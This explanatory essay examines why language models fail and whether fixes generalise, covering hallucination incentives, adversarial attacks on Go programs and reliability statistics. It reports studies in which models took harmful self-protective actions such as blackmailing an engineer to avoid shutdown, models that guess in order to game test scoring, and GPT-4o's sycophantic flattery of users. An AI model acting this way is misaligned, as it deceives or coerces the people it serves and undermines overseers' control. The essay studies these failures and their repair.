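Shortcuts and the trouble with rare answers may also share a cause. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) models both using how often a cue and a task appear together in the training data, which is the cue's frequency multiplied by how often it comes with that task. Suppose one cue makes up 2% of all cues and comes with its usual task half the time, while another makes up 0.1% and always comes with its own task. The first pair is then ten times as frequent as the second (1% against 0.1%), so a model may follow the first cue even when the rest of the prompt shows that the second is the right one.

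### Grading that rewards guessing

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements, such as an invented birthday. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that training on text initially causes hallucinations, and that they persist because of the way people grade models.

The first part of the argument compares producing a statement with judging one. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. Make up a quiz in which half the items come from error-free training text and half are errors picked at random. To mark the quiz with a language model, call a statement valid if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/E. If m is the share of the quiz that this method marks wrongly, then the chance that the model's own output is an error satisfies

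error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. Training on next-token prediction pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities.

The method can misclassify statements in two ways, and both mean that the model itself produces errors. It can mark an error as valid. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the quiz, but the model produces any error above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/E, more than twice its share of the quiz. The method can also mark a valid statement as an error because the model gives it too little probability. If δ is small, the model gives the statements below the threshold about the same total probability as they have in the training text. The valid ones can have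 a total probability of at most V/E, so errors get the rest.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"). If the method marks 10% of a birthday quiz wrongly and δ is zero, the model's error rate on birthdays is at least 20% minus 2/364, or about 19.5%.

Kalai and colleagues also show that the error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Their reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of using the number of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a newly trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower by a correction that shrinks as the data grows, from about 12 percentage points with a million training examples to about half a point with a billion.

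These bounds apply only to models straight after their initial training on text. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, so hallucination is not inevitable. The inequality also holds whatever the reason for a high m. A model might mark the quiz badly because a fact never appeared in its training data or because its input was split into tokens rather than letters. The inequality therefore connects several causes to the same kind of error, rather than identifying a common cause of hallucinations.

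The second part of the argument does involve a single cause, which is how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who choose models and training methods by these scores will end up with models that guess.

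If so, a model's willingness to guess should depend on what it expects a wrong answer to cost. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with and without a note that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should make its best guess:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
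| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Adding the one-line note to the prompt removes GPT-5-mini's low error rate. It then guesses almost as often as o4-mini and is slightly more accurate, so its low error rate on the plain questions came from declining to answer.

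Larger models also guessed less when the prompt set a higher penalty for mistakes, but they still answered too often. With penalties equivalent to losing three or nine points per error, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Since the prompt stated the penalty, these scores suggest poor calibration as well as a habit of guessing.

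Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. It cut errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, in GPT-5's case from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With one point off for each wrong answer, the remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

Training experiments test the cause more directly. *KARL* (2026) trained models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy improved, but the models stopped declining any questions. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), raising the reward for "I don't know" cut a small Qwen model's wrong answers on multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%, but the model then declined 41% of the questions, including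 some it could have answered correctly.

So changing the reward changes how much a model guesses, as the explanation predicts, but getting the amount right is difficult. The reward for "I don't know" had no such effect on open-ended questions because the model rarely gave that reply, which left training almost nothing to reinforce. In *KARL*, fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer could lead small models to decline every question before they had learned to find the right answers.

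These results don't establish how much of the hallucination in today's leading models comes from incentives and how much from missing knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the analysis by Kalai and colleagues names both causes without separating them. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest reply to each is different.

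In 2026, language models still often gave wrong answers when they could have declined to answer. Live in the Future reports figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which answered 57% of the questions on a knowledge test correctly, the highest score until then. On 86% of the remaining questions, a share called the hallucination rate, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It was therefore wrong on about 37% of all the questions.

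### Inside and outside the training data

Marcus's explanation is much broader than these five. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he argues that neural networks generalise within their training distribution but tend to break down outside it. The training distribution is the kinds of examples in the training data and how often each occurs. Marcus has made this argument since 1998, when he showed that simple networks failed at elementary mathematics and sentence prediction on examples that differed enough from those in training. A year later, he reported that seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that the standard networks of the time could not.

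His newer evidence comes from a study by Apple researchers that used the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Anthropic's Claude solved the puzzle in fewer than 80% of attempts with seven discs and in almost none with eight. OpenAI's o3-mini did no better, and giving a model the solution method did not help.

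Seven discs take at least 127 moves and eight take 255. If a model made mistakes at a constant rate per move and solved 80% of the seven-disc puzzles, it should still solve about 64% of those with eight, so random slips don't explain such a steep drop. The model may fail to keep following the method, as Marcus thinks, or it may reach a limit on the length of its answer. Commenters on his article said that other models had solved eight or nine discs for them, but a few successes don't show that those models can do it reliably.

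Marcus concedes that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, but he calls the models' failure embarrassing, partly because programs that solve the puzzle are freely available on the web. Their availability makes it hard to say whether the eight-disc puzzle is outside the training distribution. The training data probably includes the rules, the method and the code, but it may not include a written list of all 255 moves. If people decide what is outside the distribution only after seeing where a model fails, no result can count against the claim that models fail outside it.

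The same issue arises with counting letters. Kalai and colleagues conclude that how a model handles the task probably matters more than how unfamiliar the question is. They consider that questions like the one about "DEEPSEEK" may be unlike anything in the training data, but R1 counts letters reliably and probably learned from data similar to V3's.

A fair test has to establish in advance which tasks are unfamiliar, as *Beyond Memorization* does by checking its invented stories against published puzzles. Researchers can also vary one measurable property, such as the length of the answer. Even then, a model may fail because the task is hard for some other reason.

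Language models have quickly improved at puzzles with many steps. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on 20 kinds of logic puzzle. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none, o3 solved 3% in early 2025, and success rates rose sharply from November 2025. This counts against the idea that language models inherently can't follow rules over many steps. But developers may have trained the newer models on similar puzzles, which would bring those puzzles within the training distribution. In that case, the results wouldn't refute Marcus's claim, but the claim would rule out fewer and fewer tasks.

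Research mathematics is harder to explain this way. A proof that nobody had found before 2026 cannot have been in the training data, so new results such as the computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem show that models can do more than repeat or lightly rework what they have read. Marcus could reply that the models combined familiar steps in a new way, but most human proofs do that too. If every new combination of known steps counts as part of the distribution, very little is left outside it.

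However, new proofs show capability more than reliability, since a team can run many attempts and keep one that a proof checker accepts. They are therefore compatible with a weaker version of Marcus's claim, that models become less reliable as tasks become less like their training data. The cipher results, including those for o1-preview, support this version, which allows that a better model can be less affected without being immune.

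### One gap or several

| Cause | Whether it still produces failures | What reduces or bypasses it |
|---|---|---|
| Letters hidden in tokens | Yes, when a model answers without spelling the word out | Writing out the letters, or running code |
| Rare answers and tasks | Less than in 2023, and mostly on harder tasks | Training to reason, or running code |
| Facts learned in one direction | Probably, for obscure facts that a model has to recall | Training in both directions, or searching |
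| Cues that work only in training data | Yes on altered puzzles, less on school mathematics | Reasoning before answering |
| Rewards for guessing | Yes, with large differences between models | Scoring that penalises errors, or comparing several answers |

The experiments on removing causes suggest that these failures don't all come from a single fault. If they did, properly fixing one failure should have helped with the others. But models that were given the spelling of their tokens counted better and still couldn't reverse a word. Training a model on reversed facts doesn't train it to say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, and rewarding that response teaches it no new facts. None of the five causes obviously explains mistakes in visual perception, which are now the largest source of errors on easy questions.

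Three of the causes are related, though. Rare answers, one-way facts and misleading cues all depend on which patterns appear in the training text and how often, so they can be seen as different results of learning to predict text. Supporters of the systematic-gap view can reasonably call that a common origin, but it doesn't give developers a single fix. Reversed facts need different training data, and rare tasks improved when OpenAI trained a model to reason.

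Reasoning in steps and using tools come closest to a general remedy. They help with letters, ciphers and puzzles, probably because these tasks become easy when split into small steps. They help less when the model lacks a fact and can't look it up, and a model can still guess after reasoning at length.

A bypass also works only when the model uses it. A model that can count letters perfectly by spelling out the word will still get the count wrong when it answers straight away. Developers may know the cause and the remedy, but a user just sees a model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong about the same word.

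## What repairing one failure does to the others

A developer who knows the cause of a failure still has to choose a repair. Suppose the shop whose agent miscounted the days wants to stop it from paying late refunds. It has at least six options:

| Repair | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More training examples | The model's parameters | Train the model on thousands of date calculations |
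| Different rewards | Which behaviour training reinforces | Give no reward for a refund that breaks a rule |
| Instructions | The text the model receives with each request | Tell the agent to list the days before counting them |
| Filters | Which outputs take effect, or which examples the model learns from | Block payments after the deadline |
| Outside tools | Which parts of the job the model does itself | Have a calendar program count the days |
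| A better general model | Almost everything | Replace the model with its successor |

Training changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so new examples about dates can affect answers that have nothing to do with dates. Instructions don't change the parameters, and the shop can withdraw them in minutes, but the agent receives them in every conversation, including those where they don't apply. A filter on payments affects only that step. It stops every late refund, however the customer words the request, but not a refund of the wrong amount.

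### Three questions about a repair

When people say that a failure has gone away, they usually mean that the published example now comes out right. Anyone who wants to know what a repair achieved has to ask more than that:

1. Does the reported case now pass?
2. Do unseen cases of the same kind pass?
3. Did anything else get worse?

Testers can check the reported case by rerunning the original prompt a few times. To check unseen cases, they need new tasks that weren't used to make the repair, and they must decide which cases are the same kind. A late refund for shoes is clearly the same kind of case as a late refund for a coat, but a miscounted hotel stay may not be. Side effects are the hardest to check because they could appear in any task, and testers can only find the ones their tests cover.

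The view that failures can be fixed one by one depends on favorable answers to all three questions. If repairs fix the reported cases but not unseen ones, developers can work through a list of failures for years without making the model much more reliable. If each repair also breaks something else, the number of failures may not fall at all.

### Misleading cues in photographs

A well-known example of side effects comes from programs that classify pictures. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which a network has to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, 95% of the city cars stand in front of a city background, such as an alley, and 95% have a city object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear just as often with country backgrounds and objects, such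 as forest roads and cows. A network can therefore do well in training by using the background or the object and ignoring the car.

Li and colleagues tested many ways of preventing this. One method gives more weight in training to the groups of pictures on which the network does worst, which requires someone to label the misleading cue in each picture. They tried it with labels for the background, for the object, and for both. They also tested a method of their own:

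| Training | Accuracy when both cues are typical of the training set | Points lost when the background misleads | Points lost when the object misleads | Points lost when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object labelled | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

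The accuracy column is an average weighted by how common each combination of cues was in training, so typical pictures dominate it.

The background repair cut the loss from misleading backgrounds from 15.3 points to 4.2, so a tester who checked only the backgrounds would have called it a success. But the network had also come to rely more on the objects, and the loss from misleading objects more than doubled. Correcting for the objects had the opposite effect. Each repair still reduced the loss on pictures where both cues misled, from about 69 points to about 55, so neither simply moved the problem from one cue to the other.

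Li and colleagues' own method trains several versions of the network's last layer, each on pictures with one cue altered, for example by swapping the background. Another part of the network estimates which alteration a new picture most resembles and weights the versions accordingly. The method greatly reduced the network's reliance on both cues, but the researchers had to know in advance which cues to alter.

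That knowledge is often missing. In ImageNet, a widely used set of photographs, Li and colleagues found that many training pictures of cardboard boxes carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on every test picture, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Repairs had smaller side effects on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on pictures with altered textures raised the watermark's effect on the box category from 30 points to 36, a difference of only three pictures, because the test set has 50 pictures of boxes.

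*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real data contain several misleading cues and that any collection of edited pictures covers only some of them. Training data alone can't generally show which cues will mislead, because two explanations can fit the same data but imply that different cues will keep working elsewhere.

### Go programs and opponents built to beat them

Go programs are a good test of whether repairs cover unseen cases, because every game has a winner and researchers can train an opponent to look for weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups. KataGo misjudges how safe the ring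 is, and the opponent captures it. One of the researchers learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from hand-made positions with such rings. For the second, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest opponent and then training the opponent against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new program on a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's usual type was the cause of the weakness.

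They then trained new opponents against each finished defence. "Visits" in the table measure how much the defending program searches before each move:

| Defending program | Games won by the original attacker | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 97% (4,096 visits) | – |
| KataGo in December 2023, after practice with rings | 0% | 65% (4,096 visits) |
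| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent at most | 81% (512 visits) |
| New program with a vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

Practice with rings fixed the reported case, but other attacks of the same kind still worked. The new attackers also used rings but varied their size, position or the stones inside. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but training the programs against one did not protect them against the others. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the newer attacks to its practice games. The researchers trained another attacker, which used a longer and larger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search visits per move.

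Another attack uses no rings and instead gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo may have had this weakness before the defence was added.

The results partly support the piecemeal view. In the nine rounds of training, KataGo kept beating the attackers from all earlier rounds, so new repairs did not undo the old ones. Attacks also became harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% at 65,536 visits, after training with about a quarter of the computing power that the defended program had used.

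Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing power than finding it. In the nine rounds, the search for attacks used 18 times as much as the defence. They suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks, but nobody knows how large that collection would have to be.

These win rates come from games against an opponent that keeps searching until it finds a weakness. They are a good guide to what a fraudster might do to a refund agent, but a weaker guide to how it will handle ordinary customers. Most customers are not trying to make the agent fail, and KataGo's ring problem likewise rarely mattered to people who played it normally.

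### Training on the test and training on reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison that the Go experiments did not, between training a language model on cases like the failure and training it on something more general. The failure was serious, because in fictional scenarios Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions to protect themselves or reach a goal. In one scenario, an AI that is about to be shut down discovers that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and can blackmail him.

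The researchers began by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. They measured how often it still misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then tried training data in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and data in which the AI faced no dilemma itself but advised a user who did:

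| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the tests much less than the scenarios did, but achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on it also did best overall in a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the similar scenarios had not reduced misbehaviour in such audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios similar to a test is risky, because it makes the test less able to detect a remaining problem.

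An unfamiliar setting was not enough by itself. While preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of test runs, so the quality of the reasons in the replies seems to have mattered a great deal.

The researchers also tried indirect training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none specifically about blackmail. This reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from this type of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

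Kutasov and colleagues also propose an explanation for the failure. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of the model using tools on its own. They think the model fell back in unfamiliar scenarios on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. This explanation fits the result of one test, in which Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

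Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. After the company trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from the tests, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

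Broad training may not work as well elsewhere. The researchers tried many sets of training data, so the best set may have done better in the tests partly by luck. They don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also think narrow training makes sense for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules).

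Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team seven months after the Kutasov study, he wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found some training that carried over after trying plenty that did not. Finding the cause of a failure may also become harder, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason for studying what happens inside them.

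### Removing bad examples

Deleting the training examples that show a bad habit is often surprisingly ineffective at keeping a model from learning it, Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, which describes research at Google DeepMind. Developers often train a model on answers written by another model, called the teacher. Engels and Nanda studied three traits of a Gemini model trained this way: expressing negative emotions, getting confused about dates, and resorting to blackmail in the same kind of fictional scenario that Anthropic used.

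The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher model. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed both behaviours, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not, so the remaining answers must have been enough to pass the behaviours on. Engels and Nanda consider several explanations, including mild signs of a behaviour that a filter misses, but could not identify exactly which data were responsible.

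This weakens the idea that each failure has its own small source that developers can remove. It counts less against repair in general, because replacing the answers with better ones worked.

### Ten failures repaired one at a time

The best recent evidence that developers can repair failures separately is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent worked on one failure. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, and used the results to improve the method.

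The study addresses all three questions about a repair:

- **Reported cases:** the best methods greatly reduced each failure on the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve.
- **Unseen cases:** the improvement carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not used, to audits in the form of long conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.
- **Side effects:** the repaired models largely kept their general capability.

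The agents' best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

These repairs were broader than the fix for KataGo's rings, probably in part because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. There were three for privacy violations, for example, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). A method that exploits a quirk of one test is less likely to improve the other two.

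But all ten failures were already understood well enough to have public benchmarks, which a newly discovered failure lacks. Repairing ten failures separately also doesn't show that a developer could combine all ten repairs in one model without any of them interfering with another.

### Errors that nobody set out to fix

Sometimes a failure goes away without anyone working on it. In the clearest documented case, McCoy and colleagues found that the trouble language models had with rare versions of simple tasks had almost disappeared in o1-preview after OpenAI trained it to reason.

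The training data is unlikely to have included such tasks, because they have little practical use and the model improved on several unrelated ones, though nobody outside OpenAI can rule this out. Training in reasoning probably gave the model a method that works for all of these tasks.

A repair can be broad and still leave a related failure in place, as this one did with o1-preview's preference for probable answers.

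### Regressions between versions

A better general model fixes the most failures at once, but it can also cause regressions, which average scores hide. Suppose an old version gets 900 of 1,000 tasks right and a new one gets 920. The new version might have fixed 20 tasks and broken none, or fixed 100 and broken 80. In the second case, a product that relied on any of those 80 tasks could stop working properly.

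To count regressions, testers run the old and new versions of a model on the same tasks and sort the results into four groups: right both times, wrong both times, repaired, and regressed. The change in the total score equals the number repaired minus the number regressed.

Random variation makes both of those numbers too large. If the old version solves a task with probability p and the new one with probability q, a single run of each will show a regression with probability p(1 − q) and a repair with probability q(1 − p). If a model solves every task 90% of the time and an update raises this to 95%, 4.5% of tasks will look like regressions and 9.5% like repairs, even though the model has not become worse at any task. The difference between the two figures still correctly gives the five-point improvement.

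Testers can estimate the effect of chance by running the old version twice and comparing the results. In this example, 9% of tasks would appear to have regressed even though nothing had changed. To find out which tasks have become worse, testers have to run each one many times on both versions. They also have to include tasks that the old version got right. In 2022, Davis criticised the omission of such tasks.

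Even when nobody has counted regressions, published scores limit how many there can be. On SimpleBench, Claude Fable 5.1 missed the equivalent of about 29 of the 213 questions, so at most about 29 can be regressions from Claude Fable. It scored about ten questions higher than Claude Fable, so it repaired about ten more than it broke, or between about ten and 39 in total. GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5, with seven or eight more regressions than repairs, unless the drop was noise.

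### OpenAI's withdrawn update

A regression can also affect behaviour that no test covers. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change rewarded the model for replies like those users had given a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

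OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Changing the instructions was faster, but only restoring the old version undid the whole update, including its intended improvements.

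OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. These should catch another update that makes a model sycophantic, but they can't catch a side effect that nobody has thought of. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests won't find everything, so it also promised to give more weight to the impressions of people who try models before release, and to consider a trial phase with volunteers.

The case partly supports both views. An identifiable set of changes caused this single failure, and the company reversed it within days. But each change had passed its own tests, so a developer who judges every repair separately could have made the same mistake.

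### When a repair carries over

When someone can state exactly what must not happen, the most dependable repair is a rule in ordinary software. If a shop's payment system blocks refunds after 30 days, the agent can't issue a late one, even when the request is unlike any it has handled before. The rule stops every late refund but doesn't fix any other failure.

Many failures have no such boundary. Nobody can write a rule that identifies every sycophantic reply or every misread picture, so developers must rely on training. Training is more likely to carry over to new cases when it supplies what the model lacked than when it only supplies the right answers to known cases. Sonnet 4 improved more when it was trained on reasons for good behaviour than on examples of it, and o1-preview improved at tasks for which it had probably seen few examples. KataGo practised with rings for well over a year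 and still did not learn to judge them in general.

The systematic-gap view is therefore right about the most common kind of repair, training a model on reported failures. Unless tests on new cases show otherwise, it is safer to assume that such a repair fixes only those failures and close copies of them. Several of the repairs above did more, so the view goes too far if it holds that none can. Developers still can't reliably tell in advance which training will carry over to new situations. Anthropic's researchers found out by trying many versions and testing each on situations not covered in training.

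## From a list of failures to a failure rate

A repair that carries over to new cases removes a kind of failure, but it doesn't show how often the whole system still fails. Even long lists of failures and repairs don't show this, because they leave out how many times people used the system. They also leave out its operational profile, which is the mix of tasks people actually use it for and how often each occurs.

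California's records of self-driving tests show how much the amount of use matters. Companies that test there have to report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves self-driving mode. Pan and colleagues analysed four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in the rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (could be chance) |
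| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (could be chance) |

Waymo had the most disengagements, but its cars drove about 2.7 million miles and had the lowest rate per mile. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements but seven times Waymo's rate. Only Cruise and Pony AI clearly showed reliability growth, the engineering term for a falling failure rate. However, a disengagement is not a crash, and a car can behave dangerously without one.

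The operational profile can matter just as much. Suppose a shop's agent fails on 5% of refund requests and 0.1% of questions about deliveries. If 2% of customers want refunds and the rest ask about deliveries, the agent fails about 0.2% of the time. After Christmas, when 40% want refunds, the same agent fails about 2% of the time, ten times as often.

Counting repairs can mislead in a similar way. A system might have 100 failure modes, one that occurs once in 100 tasks and 99 that each occur once in a million tasks. A developer who repaired those 99 would fix 99% of the failure modes but prevent only about 1% of the failures.

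Real software can be almost as uneven. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM reported how often individual faults caused failures in the company's large software products. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure at a single installation about once in 5,000 years. A small share of the faults caused most of the failures that customers saw. Adams advised against installing every available correction as a precaution, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

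### Three thousand trials without a failure

The simplest way for a developer to estimate a failure rate is to draw n tasks at random from actual use, try the system on them, and count the failures. This method ignores the underlying faults and any repairs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. When none occur, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

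A developer therefore needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure to show that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. If one task fails, the developer needs about 4,700 tasks in total.

The rule has four assumptions:

- The tasks have the same mix as those in actual use. A critic's trick questions don't, and neither do most benchmarks.
- The trials are independent. Running 300 tasks ten times each gives 3,000 trials, but if the model always fails on the same tasks, the repeats add almost nothing and the bound is 1% rather than 0.1%.
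- Whoever marks the results recognises every failure.
- The system does not change during the test or afterwards.

The last assumption is a problem whenever a company replaces a model, because strictly the count of successful trials starts again from zero. Engineers have long used an older machine's record as evidence about its successor, but Littlewood, Salako and colleagues point out that this is harder to justify for software. They propose a deliberately cautious way to combine the old record with tests of the new system.

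The rule also shows that very low failure rates are impractical to confirm by testing. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered aircraft control software, for which a common target was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Under the rule, confirming that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000. Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular alternative, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. The failure rate calculated for the combined system is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take as much testing as before.

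Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. If an engineer at first treats all failure rates as equally likely, and then watches a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without one is only about 50%. Confidence that it will run without failure for much longer than it was tested has to come from other evidence, such as an analysis of the design.

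For most uses of language models, a failure rate far higher than one in a billion hours is acceptable, and a program can run thousands of tasks overnight. It is usually harder to mark the answers and obtain tasks that match actual use.

### Failure modes seen only once

Statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate to find the chance that the next task will show a new kind of failure, which the 3/n rule doesn't measure. Kalai and colleagues built their argument about birthdays on this method. If an agent attempts 10,000 tasks and 25 failure modes appear exactly once, the chance of a new failure mode on the next task is about 25/10,000, or 0.25%.

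If a task picked at random from the 10,000 had come last, it would have shown a new failure mode only if that mode appeared in none of the other 9,999. Assuming that each task shows at most one failure mode, this is true of exactly 25 tasks, or 0.25%. Like the 3/n rule, the estimate assumes that the mix of tasks and the system stay the same. It is also rough because it is based on only 25 failure modes, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.35%.

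If people then use the agent for a million tasks a day, about 2,500 tasks on the first day will fail in ways that the test missed. Someone could write a long article about these new kinds of failure, although the agent has a 99.75% chance of avoiding them on any one task.

The estimate, like the number of failure modes in a catalogue, depends on how finely someone sorts the failures. If every failure counts as its own mode, every mode appears once, and the estimate equals the overall failure rate. If there are only eight broad modes, all eight will soon have appeared several times, and the estimate falls to zero. Anyone who claims that a model keeps failing in new ways, or that it has stopped doing so, therefore needs to have chosen a sorting rule in advance.

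### A worst case for faults that survive

Neither method takes account of repairs. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a limit on how unreliable a program can be after people have used it for a long time and repaired every fault that showed itself. They make three assumptions:

1. Removing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures.
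2. The mix of inputs stays the same, so each fault has a constant failure rate.
3. Someone notices the first failure from each fault and corrects the fault at once.

Take a fault that causes failures at a rate λ. The chance that it causes none during a time T, and so survives, is e^(−λT). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after T is its rate multiplied by its chance of survival:

λe^(−λT)

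The derivative of this with respect to λ is (1 − λT)e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. The contribution is largest at that point, where it equals 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. No fault can contribute more on average, whatever its rate. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

N/(eT)

The same bound holds if T is a number of tasks instead of a length of time. After 10,000 tasks, three different faults would contribute as follows:

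| The fault causes a failure once in | Chance that it has survived | Expected failures per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 tasks | 37% | 37 |
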